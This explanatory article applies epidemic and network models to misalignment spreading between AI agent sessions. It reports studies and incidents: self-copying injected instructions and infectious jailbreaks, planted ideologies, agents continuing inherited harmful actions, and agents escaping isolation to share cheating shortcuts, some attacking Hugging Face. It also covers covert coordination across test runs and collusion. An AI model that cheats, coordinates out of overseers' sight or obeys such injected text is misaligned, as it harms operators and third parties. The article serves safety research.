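# Contagion thresholds for misalignment in networks of AI agents

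## What does it mean for misalignment to spread between AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads a task, uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results and chooses its next step. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what an agent's developers, operators or users want. Most research on it concerns one model at a time, but agents now read much text written by other agents. A harmful instruction, opinion or trick in one agent's output can change what a second agent does, which may in turn change what a third does. Researchers call this contagion, and they use mathematical models of epidemics and crowd behaviour to study when it dies out and when it takes over a population of agents.

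### Sessions and channels

Misalignment spreads between agent sessions rather than between models. An *agent session* is one running copy of a model with its own context (the text it currently has in view), tools and memory. Many sessions can run on the same model at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine without internet access. The agents could still read much of one another's writing, because they claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database and submitted their proofs to a shared code repository. They used the database and repository for ordinary, useful work, but harmful text would spread through them in the same way.

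Direct messages are the most obvious channel. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent in a team in Claude Code, a programming tool, has its own context and messages the others directly. Shared files are a slower channel, since an agent may read a file a week after another agent wrote it. Tool output is also a channel when the tool fetches something another agent could have written, such as a public web page. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

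Text in an agent's memory files remains after an operator wipes the agent's context, and how often it spreads depends a good deal on which file holds it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave agents one file that the software inserts into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, and let them create other files. Agents with the planted text in the system prompt infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. The rate was 17% when the text was only in another file, mostly because the agent never raised the subject after restarting.

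Some channels exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 deployments of public software for testing agents, much of which runs many supposedly independent agents in parallel. In one deployment, two agents' containers (the compartments meant to keep them apart) shared a default network. The team started a small service in one container and used the other to read three newly created markers from it. Cutting off the receiving container's network closed the path. No model took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether agents would find such a path by themselves.

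Reading a text can change what an agent does because a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request, a colleague's message and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and applications cannot reliably separate the trusted instructions from the untrusted content. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) identifies this as the weakness behind indirect prompt injection, the hijacking of an agent through material it reads. The hijacking does not alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training. One session can therefore pursue a harmful plan while another session of the same model works normally, and clearing both context and memory removes the change in behavior.

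A session is *infected* while it pursues or passes on the harmful instruction, strategy or stance. Wu and colleagues classify a session that has received the harmful text but not acted on it as "exposed" rather than infected. The *seed* is the first infected session, which did not catch the behaviour from another agent. An attacker may have planted it, or it may have developed the behaviour on its own. *Recovery* is an infected session's return to normal behaviour, through its own correction or an outside reset. Recovery brings no lasting immunity, because the session can read the same text again.

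The phrase "pursues or passes on" covers two different behaviors. An agent that acts on a harmful plan but tells no one does damage without spreading the plan, while an agent that relays the plan can spread it without acting on it. Experimenters also measure infection differently. In one of their set-ups, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the planted ideology, whereas Wu and colleagues counted prohibited actions that the agent carried out. The infection rates from the two experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

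### Four things that can spread

An attacker can write an instruction that tells an agent to copy it. Papadopoulos and colleagues produced such texts by having a language model mutate candidates and keeping the ones that spread best. The texts called for actions ranging from writing a small advertisement into a file to deleting files from a user's home directory, and the successful ones asked to be copied exactly. Another example is the infectious jailbreak, an input that overrides a model's safety training and reproduces in the next agent. An affected agent is misaligned in the sense that it serves an outsider against its own operator, though this could equally be called a security breach. The agent's reasons may still look innocent. The deletion text, for example, presented the job as tidying up after a previous user.

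Beliefs and ideologies spread by persuasion. The same team planted four themes in small groups of coding agents: whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. One infected group started a project to translate whale calls, which was unrelated to its assigned work. This is misalignment because no operator gave the agents that goal, whether or not the goal is harmful. Beliefs also change as they spread, because each agent restates them in its own words. After passing through several agents, one text about American dominance had become a remark about the Linux machines the agents were running on. In some chains, the share of newly infected agents held steady while the ideology faded, so a count of infected agents can overstate how far the original idea spread.

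A harmful shortcut can spread between agents without an attacker or a shared ideology. An agent stuck on its task notices that it could take the answers from somewhere off limits and writes this down where others can read it, and agents stuck on similar tasks follow. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other traded such ideas on an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In such cases, the agents still pursue roughly the goal they were assigned, a passing score, but the means they use are misaligned.

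Agents can conform to a majority without hearing an argument for its position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions, then repeatedly picked one copy, showed it what all the others currently supported and asked for its own view. On one question about gender, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split consistently settled on the same side. When 45 of the 50 started on the opposite side, virtually every run ended on that side. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, but they measure it against what the group would have chosen from an even start, not against what any person wants. It becomes misalignment in the usual sense when the majority position is harmful. Outside opinion polls, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative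 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports conformity and collusion-like coordination, at non-trivial rates, among agents that nobody had instructed to conform or collude.

Contagion changes only what existing sessions do. It doesn't involve a model copying its own weights to another machine, which would create a new running copy, perhaps beyond its developer's reach.

Ordinary malware is different again because it infects computers, typically through software faults, whether or not any agent reads it. This remains true when AI drives the malware. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, reported on a prototype worm that its makers built in an isolated virtual environment. It uses a freely downloadable model to attack device after device, so the model is part of the malware and the devices are its targets. The distinction is not always sharp,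 though. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which an agent runs an install script that overwrites the agent's standing instructions, so ordinary code produces an infected session.

### Originating a strategy and adopting one

An agent that would almost never think up a harmful strategy may still go along with one already under way. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios to test this, each an administrative or technical task in which the agent could take one prohibited action. The agent received a legitimate task in the normal version and an openly malicious request in the second. In the third, it inherited a history in which a model with weakened refusals had received the malicious request, inspected the situation and was about to take the prohibited action. The only new instruction was "Continue".

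Across the four models in the main comparison, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with an inherited history. For deepseek-v4-flash, the rate was 5% on normal tasks, 40% on direct malicious requests and 85% on inherited histories. When the experimenters cut the history off before the pending action, the same model did no harm, but it mostly stalled or ran out of time rather than taking the safe action.

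These figures support the asymmetry but probably exaggerate it for most real channels, because the harmful history was presented as the agent's own past, and a message from a colleague may well influence it less. With one run per scenario, a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%, so the experiment cannot establish that origination is rare. It also didn't test whether the infected agents would pass anything on.

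Still, the origination rate sets how often a seed appears, while the adoption rate does much to determine how far each seed spreads. If an agent originates a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 tasks, a thousand agents with a hundred tasks each will produce about ten seeds. Whether that means ten isolated incidents or one very large one depends on what the other agents do when they read about the shortcut, which tests of agents working alone on clean tasks do not measure.

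### Contagion and common cause

Many agents can fail in the same way without any of them infecting another. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes this to the same model making the same choice in a similar context. A shared model, prompt or input that produces failures in this way is a *common cause*. Anderson makes nearly the same distinction between "agent-agent spread" and "environment-agent spread", in which a feature of a shared environment makes many agents misaligned at once.

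Suppose ten agents maintain a company's software and consult the same file of working rules. Someone introduces an error into the file that makes security checks optional, and by the afternoon all ten agents are skipping them. Each agent got the error from the file, so the same thing would have happened if they had no contact with each other, even though it looks like an epidemic from outside. Correcting the file fixes the problem, provided that every agent rereads it and has kept nothing from the old version.

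Now suppose that one of the ten has copied the faulty rule into its own memory and repeats it to other agents that ask for advice. Correcting the file no longer helps. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes both steps in widely used agent software. Later runs inherit a contaminated entry from a memory buffer, and shared context passes one agent's contaminated output to the next. This account is based on the software's design rather than on recorded incidents.

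If agents keep skipping the checks after the file is repaired, that does not prove contagion, because each agent may still be following the faulty version it read earlier. A better test is to start a new agent after the repair. If it also begins to skip the checks, and no copy of the old file remains, it picked up the habit from another agent. The engineer could also leave the faulty file in place and cut the links between the agents. A common cause would then keep producing new failures, but contagion would not. If an infected agent wrote the faulty line, the file was itself a channel for contagion.

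Real events can combine contagion with a common cause. METR found that many of the OpenAI agents that looked for a way to cheat in July 2026 had received impossible tasks by mistake. These agents therefore had a common reason to seek what the message board offered. This complicates any claim about how connections between agents affect how common misalignment is, because extra links can make contagion worse but don't change how many agents a bad prompt reaches directly.

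### Three meanings of "threshold"

Models of contagion come from two families. The first includes epidemic theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and is used to track infections from person to person and work out whether each case produces more than one new case. It also includes percolation theory, first used to study when fluid can pass through a porous material. Percolation theory describes when scattered links join into a connected whole, and it shows how a network's layout helps or hinders an epidemic. The second family goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who studied riots and similar collective behaviour in the 1970s. In his model, each person joins in once enough others have, rather than after a single contact, and the number required varies from person to person.

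Both families use the word "threshold", and the literature on AI agents has taken three meanings from them. The *outbreak threshold* of a population is the point at which, while few agents are infected, each infected agent infects one other on average. Above this threshold, misalignment that starts in one agent can spread to a lasting share of a large population, while below it the spread dies out. The *adoption threshold* of an individual agent is the share of its neighbours that must have adopted something before it does. *Critical mass* refers to a group of committed agents, which promote one position and never change it. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of conventions among AI agents, defines it as the smallest such group that leads everyone to adopt its position.

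A population can be safe by one of these measures and vulnerable by another. Suppose 100 agents all see each other, and each adopts a practice only when at least 30% of the others have, so the adoption threshold is 30%. A single seed agent would convert no one, so the population is far below the outbreak threshold. But 30 committed agents would convert the other 70 at once, while 29 would convert none. The critical mass is therefore also 30%, but it equals the adoption threshold only because every agent has the same threshold and sees all the others.

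## When does one infected agent start an outbreak?

The outbreak threshold applies to simple contagion, in which each exposure to an infected agent has its own chance of passing on the infection, so a single message can be enough. Whether one infected agent starts an outbreak depends mostly on the reproduction number R, the average number of agents that an infected agent infects while few agents are infected.

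### The parts of R

Suppose an infected session passes text to other agents at a rate λ, and each recipient becomes infected with probability q, the transmission probability. Suppose also that infected sessions recover at a rate γ, so that an infection lasts 1/γ on average. Then

R = λq / γ

Wu and colleagues use this formula for a population of identical agents. They also write it as R = dq, where d = λ/γ is the number of agents an infected session reaches before it recovers.

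A session that hands work to two other agents an hour and stays infected for five hours reaches ten agents. R is then 0.8 if q is 0.08, and 1.2 if q is 0.12. A test of single agents would show little difference between these cases, since 92% of recipients ignore the harmful text in the first and 88% in the second, but only the second is above the outbreak threshold.

The variable d counts different agents, because ten messages to the same agent can cause at most one new infection. The infectious period also has to include the time that anything the session wrote remains available. If an operator resets a session after an hour but its note stays in a shared folder for a week, the note can keep infecting readers all week. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps.

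A high q doesn't guarantee an outbreak either. Agents in the inherited-history tests took the prohibited action up to 95% of the time, but Wu and colleagues warn against inferring R from this kind of benchmark, which doesn't measure how many agents a session reaches or how soon it recovers. If q is 0.95 but a session reaches only one agent, R is still below 1.

### Why the boundary is at one

The standard model of such a chain is a branching process, which tracks the infection by generation. The seed is the first generation, the agents it infects are the second, the agents they infect are the third, and so on. While the population is large and nearly all of it is uninfected, each infected agent infects R others on average, so the expected generation sizes are 1, R, R², R³, ….

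If R is below 1, these terms shrink and add up to 1/(1 − R), the expected size of the outbreak including the seed. With q at 0.08, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five cases. If R is above 1, the terms grow. With q at 0.12, the tenth generation has about six cases on average and the thirtieth about 237, and growth slows only when uninfected agents become scarce.

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applies the same sum to faults that pass between pieces of code that AI agents are working on at the same time. The sum is two cases at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. For the session that reaches ten others, these values of R correspond to q = 0.05, 0.09 and 0.099. Raising q by 0.04, from 0.05 to 0.09, adds eight cases, while raising it by only another 0.009 adds ninety.

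Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, thought that this sensitivity might help explain why large human epidemics sometimes break out with little apparent cause. They expressed the threshold as a population density, since an infected person meets more people in a crowded place. The nearest equivalent for agents is the number that read the same channel. If twice as many agents read a message board, d doubles and so does R, even though no agent has become easier to infect.

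Outbreaks at R = 0.8 average five cases, but their sizes vary widely. If every infected session contacts exactly ten others, the seed infects nobody 43% of the time, while about one outbreak in twenty grows to more than twenty cases. An operator who finds twenty infected sessions therefore can't conclude from that number alone that the population is above the threshold.

### A seed can fail even above the threshold

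An infection can die out even when R exceeds 1, because the first few infected agents may happen to infect nobody. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, calls it a common misconception that an epidemic is inevitable in this case.

The probability that one infected agent starts an outbreak is 1 − α, where α is the probability that the chain of infections it starts dies out. That chain dies out only if the chains started by each agent it infects die out too. If the first agent infects i others, the probability that all their chains die out is αⁱ, assuming the chains are independent. So α equals the average of αⁱ over the possible values of i, weighted by the probability of each.

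The answer depends on how the number of new infections varies from one infected agent to the next. A common assumption is the Poisson distribution, which describes an agent with many contacts, each of which has a small chance of becoming infected. The average is then exp(−R(1 − α)). Writing s = 1 − α for the chance of a large outbreak gives

s = 1 − exp(−Rs)

Zero always solves this equation, and it is the only solution when R is 1 or less. When R is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the chance of a large outbreak. At R = 1.2 that chance is about 0.31, so most seeds still fail to start one. At R = 2 it is about 0.80.

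Most chains that die out do so early. At R = 1.2, 30% of seeds infect no other agent, and 43% of chains have ended by the second generation. By the tenth generation 65% have ended, and 69% will eventually die out while small. A chain that is still going after ten generations has about a 91% chance of becoming a large outbreak. Miller simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 and likewise found, for R = 2, many small outbreaks, many large ones and very few in between.

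### Superspreading

Transmission is often much more uneven than the Poisson distribution allows. In superspreading, a few infected agents cause most of the new infections and many cause none. Superspreading changes the chance of a large outbreak even when R stays the same, because R is only an average.

| How infected agents transmit | Chance of a large outbreak, R = 1.2 | Chance of a large outbreak, R = 2 |
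|---|---|---|
| Each reaches exactly ten others | 34% | 84% |
| Poisson distribution | 31% | 80% |
| Steady transmission until recovery at a random time | 17% | 50% |
| One in ten infects 12 agents (R = 1.2) or 20 (R = 2); the rest infect none | 3% | 8% |

The third row describes sessions that are equally likely to recover in any given hour, however long they have been infected. Some recover within minutes, while others stay infected for days and infect many more agents. The chance of a large outbreak in this case is 1 − 1/R. So even identical agents can differ greatly in how many others they infect when their operators reset them at random.

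Superspreading makes large outbreaks rarer, but those that occur grow faster. At R = 1.2, the tenth generation contains about six cases on average under every pattern in the table, counting chains that have died out as zero. Under the Poisson distribution, about 35% of chains survive that long, and they average 18 cases in that generation. In the most uneven pattern, fewer than 4% survive, so the survivors must average about 160.

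This makes a good safety record hard to interpret. In that most uneven pattern at R = 1.2, twenty separate seeds would all fail to start an outbreak about half the time. With Poisson transmission, this would happen about once in 2,000 times.

Some evidence suggests that superspreading occurs among AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated assistants that passed on a planted instruction through files their users shared. In its larger simulations, 53% of infected agents infected no one, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. By chance alone, roughly 40% would have infected no one. Part of the difference arose because agents infected late in a run had less time and fewer uninfected readers. But the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, so position in the network seems to have mattered too.

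An agent can be a superspreader because many others read its output or because its output is unusually infectious. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* makes this distinction for people and points out that an unusually infectious person need not be especially likely to catch the disease. An agent whose reports everyone reads may read very little itself and so seldom become infected. If the same agents both read widely and have many readers, they catch the infection early and R rises. This effect depends on the layout of the network.

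### Seeding and spread

R describes what happens after a seed appears, not how often one does. Suppose that an agent spontaneously adopts a harmful strategy with probability p each time it makes a decision, and that the agents in a population make M decisions between them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one seed is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse in a million independent decisions is about 63%. The expected number of seeds is one, but some deployments will have none and others two or more. An evaluator running a few thousand trials would almost certainly miss such a lapse, even though it is more likely than not to occur in a large deployment.

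If better training makes such lapses ten times rarer, the chance of at least one seed in a million decisions falls to about 10%. R does not change, because λq/γ does not include p. An infected session still contacts as many agents, infects the same share of them and takes as long to recover. If R was 1.2, each seed is as likely as before to start a large outbreak, and the outbreak will be just as large. If the operator then runs ten times as many agents, seeds become as common as they were before the training improved.

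Reducing the number of seeds still helps. In the example with ten handoffs and q at 0.12, it cuts the chance of at least one large outbreak over the million decisions from about 29% to 3%. Lowering q to 0.08 instead would not change how often seeds appear, but each would lead to five cases on average and none could take over a large population. Training against lapses might also make agents harder to recruit, which would lower q. Wu and colleagues make much the same distinction when they recommend training agents to reject unsafe strategies they receive as well as not to originate them.

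The seed formula is least reliable where lapses have a common cause. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. For the same average number of lapses, clustering makes a period less likely to contain any seeds, but a period that contains one may contain several. In the example, the chance of a large outbreak is 34% with one seed and 88% with five independent seeds.

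### What recovery changes

The early course of an outbreak is the same whether or not recovered agents can catch the infection again, since hardly any have recovered yet. Epidemiologists call a model with lasting immunity SIR, for susceptible, infected and recovered (or removed). In an SIS model, recovered individuals become susceptible again. Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, explains that R = 1 is the threshold in both models. Above it, an infection in an SIR model causes an epidemic that eventually ends, while in an SIS model it can settle at a level where some of the population is always infected.

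Kermack and McKendrick showed that if one infection gives complete immunity, an epidemic ends before it has reached everyone, because each infected individual meets fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease. At R = 1.2, the number of people currently infected begins to fall once the share never infected drops to 1/R, or 83%. In a well-mixed population where everyone is equally susceptible, the share ever infected follows the same equation as the Poisson chance of a large outbreak, so it is 31% at R = 1.2 and 80% at R = 2. Miller shows that superspreading leaves this share unchanged. In the most uneven pattern in the table, a seed at R = 1.2 has only a 3% chance of starting a large outbreak, but a large outbreak would still reach 31% of the population.

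Without immunity, the infection settles at the level where each infected agent infects exactly one other before recovering. If a share i of the population is infected, only the remaining 1 − i can catch the infection, so the balance is R(1 − i) = 1. The infected share is therefore 1 − 1/R, which is 17% at R = 1.2 and 50% at R = 2. These figures are lower than those for SIR, but they count only the agents infected at any one time. The infection keeps circulating, so over a long enough period nearly every agent will have had it.

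SIS usually better describes a session that an operator resets, since a reset brings no lasting immunity. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses an SIS model in which operators' resets return agents to the susceptible pool. SIR fits permanently deleted sessions only if nothing replaces them. If an operator replaces each deleted session with a new one that reads the same channels, the population has a steady supply of susceptible agents. Brauer notes that such a supply can also keep an infection going indefinitely.

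SIR fits better when recovery leaves the agent with some protection, for example if the agent saves a warning about the harmful text in its memory or the operator installs a filter that blocks that text. The protection may be narrow, since a reworded version could get past the warning or the filter.

Resets that don't give agents immunity can still end an outbreak if they come soon enough. In the example with q at 0.12, if the average infection lasts four hours instead of five, an infected agent reaches eight others instead of ten, and R falls from 1.2 to 0.96. The infection would then die out, as long as the text that infected sessions left in shared files also stopped infecting the agents that read it.

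## How do the connections between agents set the outbreak threshold?

The formula R = dq takes d, the number of agents that an infected session reaches, as given. Network models instead use a map of the connections between agents to calculate how high the transmission probability q must be before one seed can start a large outbreak.

### The percolation threshold

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) works out the threshold for infections that each individual can catch only once. In this model, each agent is a point and each connection is a line. Whether the infection would cross a line if one end were infected is decided in advance, and the line is kept with probability q. The seed then infects exactly the agents it can reach along kept lines. This turns the spread of an infection into a percolation problem. When q is low, the kept lines form many small, separate clusters.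 When q is above the *percolation threshold*, they join a fixed share of a large network into one cluster.

Here q is the probability that an infected agent infects a given neighbor at some point during its infection. If the agent passes harmful text along a connection at rate r, each such contact infects, and the infection lasts for a time τ, then q is 1 − exp(−rτ). The value of q can differ between pairs of agents, but if the differences are random and unrelated to the network's layout, the threshold depends only on the average.

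To find the threshold, Newman counts the ways onward from an agent that has just caught the infection. Let p_k be the share of agents with degree k. An agent with ten connections is at the end of ten lines, so a randomly chosen line is ten times as likely to lead to it as to an agent with one. The infection therefore arrives at an agent of degree k with probability kp_k/⟨k⟩. It came in along one connection, which leaves k − 1. The average number of onward connections, the *mean excess degree*, is

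κ = Σ (kp_k/⟨k⟩)(k − 1) = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The infection crosses each onward connection with probability q, so

R = qκ

and the branching argument puts the threshold at q = 1/κ. Only the seed is different, because the infection did not reach it along a connection and it has ⟨k⟩ ways onward on average. Below the threshold, the expected size of an outbreak is 1 + q⟨k⟩/(1 − qκ).

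Newman checked the theory by simulating outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes. In one type of network, most nodes had one or two connections and a few had more than ten, so the average degree was about 1.8 and κ was about 3. The threshold was q = 32.9% by the formula and about 32% in the simulations. A well-mixed model with the same average number of transmissions has a threshold of 55.8%, so at q = 45% it would wrongly predict that every outbreak stays small.

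### Uneven connections

The formula for κ can also be written as

κ = ⟨k⟩ − 1 + Var(k)/⟨k⟩

where Var(k) is the variance of the degrees. For a given average degree, more uneven connections mean a higher κ and a lower threshold.

Russo illustrates this with two networks of ten nodes. In the first, the nodes form a ring, so each has two connections. An infection that arrives along one can continue only along the other, so κ is 1. In the second, a hub connects to nine spokes that have no other connections. The average degree is slightly lower, at 1.8, but κ is 4. This is because half of the 18 connection ends are at the hub, where an infection can continue along eight other connections, and half are at spokes, where it can't spread further.

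Neither pattern could sustain an outbreak by itself. In the second, an infection that starts at a spoke can reach the hub and then the other spokes, where it stops. The formula applies to a large, randomly wired network with the same mix of degrees, where many hubs connect to other hubs and the threshold is 25%. In a large network where every agent has two connections, no q below 100% is enough to sustain an outbreak.

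A low threshold does not imply a large outbreak, however. Newman's equations also give the share of a population that a large outbreak infects, and two networks with the same threshold can differ widely:

| Large, randomly wired network | Average degree | κ | Threshold | Share infected in a large outbreak, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has two connections | 2 | 1 | 100% | No large outbreak |
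| One agent in ten has nine connections, the rest have one | 1.8 | 4 | 25% | 28% |
| Every agent has five connections | 5 | 4 | 25% | 95% |

In the second network, the outbreak infects 88% of the hubs but only 21% of the other agents. The hubs keep the infection going, while most agents with a single connection escape it.

### When the threshold vanishes

In some networks, hubs can make the threshold arbitrarily low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks in which the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^−γ, with γ between 2 and 3. Most nodes in these networks have few connections, but the largest hub has more connections the larger the network is. ⟨k²⟩ and κ also grow with network size, so the threshold falls, and it is zero in an infinitely large network.

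Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why, in records from 1996 to 2000, computer virus strains typically lasted for months after antivirus software could remove them, yet infected only a tiny share of computers. A model with an ordinary threshold could reproduce this only if every virus were just above the threshold. They found no such threshold in simulations on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, where nodes could catch the infection repeatedly, and weak infections persisted at very low levels. For an average degree of six, their approximation gives an infected share of about 7% when the infection rate along each connection is a tenth of the recovery rate, and about 0.25% when it is a twentieth.

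The threshold falls as the network grows. Suppose γ is 2.5, every agent has at least four connections, and the largest hub's number of connections is the square root of the number of agents. The formula then puts the threshold at 5.6% for 10,000 agents, 1.7% for a million and 0.5% for 100 million. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the 10,000-agent version to study conventions among simulated agents, and found that conventions were also easiest to overturn from the hubs.

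Which nodes the hubs tend to connect to matters less. According to *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, the threshold still vanishes for γ between 2 and 3, whether hubs tend to connect to other hubs or to nodes with few connections. For infections that nodes catch only once, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the same result for γ below 3, but its derivation assumes a network with no loops and neither tendency.

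It is unclear how many networks of AI agents are scale-free. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped the trust links among 626 agents. Agents most often had three links, and the most connected agent had 39. This distribution is uneven, but its range is too narrow to establish a scale-free pattern. The network was also more fragmented than a random network with the same average of five links per agent. Its largest connected group contained 66% of the agents, compared with about 99% expected in the random network.

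### When agents can catch the infection again

The number κ depends only on how many connections each agent has. A second formula uses the whole map, in the form of an *adjacency matrix* A, a grid with a 1 wherever two agents are connected and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose that in each time step an infected agent infects each neighbour with probability β and recovers with probability δ. Let s be the list of every agent's probability of being infected. While these probabilities are small,

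s(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)s(t) + βAs(t)

On a connected network, repeating this step soon makes the whole list grow or shrink by a constant factor, 1 − δ + βλ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The infection grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means that

β/δ > 1/λ₁

*An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines the threshold the same way. λ₁ is d when every agent has d connections, and about N when all N agents connect to one another.

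Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, argued that λ₁ sets the threshold on any undirected network, whether or not recovery brings immunity. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, agreed only for infections without immunity. They explained the difference using a single hub connected to k spokes, for which λ₁ is √k. With 100 spokes, λ₁ is 10 and the threshold for β/δ is 10%. At that rate, an infected hub infects about ten spokes before it recovers, and each has roughly a one-in-ten chance of infecting it again. The hub is therefore reinfected about once on average, just enough to keep the infection going.

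If the hub becomes immune after its first infection, this cycle cannot start. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated infections with lasting immunity on networks with γ = 4.5. For three network sizes, the eigenvalue formula predicted thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, while the degree-based formula predicted 0.31 for all three. The simulations agreed much better with 0.31.

A reset usually leaves an AI agent without immunity, so infected workers can reinfect a supervisor agent after its reset. This makes the eigenvalue formula a better guide than the degree-based estimate. *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2012) found that the eigenvalue formula was generally more accurate when reinfection was possible, but often wrong by a constant factor. The formula also assumes fixed connections. If agents keep changing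 partners, a hub is less likely to be reinfected by the agents it infected.

### Errors and collusion among agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the eigenvalue formula to false claims that spread through teams of AI agents. They gave a team's first agent instructions that included an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the claim. The claim is a factual error rather than misalignment, but it travels through the same messages. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, it eventually infected every agent, even in some teams with a designated reviewer.

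In teams organised around a supervisor, how far a claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In the LangGraph framework, a claim planted in the supervisor infected all the agents, while one planted in a worker infected 9.7% of them. In a second framework, CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the observed spread, assuming that each infected agent has an independent chance of infecting each recipient in every round. The fitted curves matched the data closely, but β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ never exceeded 0.025, so λ₁ only had to exceed about 0.07 for the claim to grow. Any network with a feedback loop meets that condition, because its λ₁ is at least 1. The experiments therefore include no case close to the threshold and cannot show whether the formula puts it in the right place.

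The formula is also unreliable for small teams. In a chain where messages travel only one way, λ₁ is zero, so the formula predicts that no infection can sustain itself. But a claim can still travel the length of the chain, and Xie and colleagues saw claims advance step by step in chain-like teams.

β was lowest, at 0.37, where agents broadcast to one another, and highest, at 0.92, where they worked in layers, which suggests that it depends on more than how gullible the agents are. Perhaps each message has less influence when an agent receives many at once, although other features of the set-ups could also explain the difference.

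*Critical Mass* (Jenkins, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes a similar argument about collusion. It derives thresholds for the number of agents, the density of their connections and the bandwidth of their communication, above which collusion sustains itself. The change is abrupt, as in percolation on a random network. A second model defines a reproduction number for corrupted behaviour that spreads along links of trust. Jenkins tested the predictions in simulations, which can show that the thresholds follow from the model but not that deployed agents behave as it assumes. Percolation may not describe collusion well, since an agent might join only after several others have.

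### Connections between code changes

Russo measured κ in public code repositories, where many agents already work side by side. The nodes are pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rather than agent sessions. Two pull requests are connected if they were open at the same time and modified at least one of the same files.

Russo gives a hypothetical example of how a fault could cross such a connection. One change to a billing program wrongly excludes the last day of each billing period. An agent working on a second change updates its copy of the code, finds that its own test now fails, and makes the test pass by excluding the last day as well. Undoing the first change no longer repairs the program, and a third change can pick up the error from the second. In this model, q is the probability that the second change is exposed to the fault, incorporates it and passes review.

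The data covered 33,105 agent-written pull requests in 2,731 repositories, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. In 1,972 of the repositories, no two changes were connected. Another 287 had too few connections for κ to be above zero. The remaining 472 varied widely:

| Repositories | Number | Median κ | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with κ above zero | 472 | 1.8 | 56% |
| With at least 30 changes | 127 | 5.35 | 19% |
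| With at least 100 changes | 29 | 13.3 | 7.5% |
| Highest κ | 1 | 283 | 0.35% |

A typical repository therefore looks safe, but thirteen repositories had thresholds below 5%, and they contained 42.5% of all the changes. One company's coding agent wrote 95.9% of the changes in those thirteen, so the finding partly reflects how people use that product.

The average number of connections understates the risk. Across the whole data set, a change had 2.6 connections on average, but κ was 107.6, so a fault that had just crossed one connection would have about forty times as many onward routes as the average suggests. The corresponding threshold of 0.93% is calculated as if all 2,731 repositories were one network, so it is not the threshold for any actual repository.

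These numbers measure opportunities for spread, and Russo observed no actual spread. Russo tried to estimate q in a pilot study by planting faults in 20 pairs of connected changes, but no pair produced a usable measurement. The pilot also replayed finished changes, which cannot respond to a fault as a working agent would. Without q, we cannot tell whether the thirteen repositories are above their thresholds or far below them.

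The maps also leave out time order. Suppose three changes, A, B and C, are opened one after another, each overlapping with the next, and a fault passes on only when the change containing it is merged. A fault in A can reach B and then C, but a fault in C can't reach A or B because both have closed by the time C is merged. The map shows the same links in both cases. It also combines connections from seven months. One change had 731 connections, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once.

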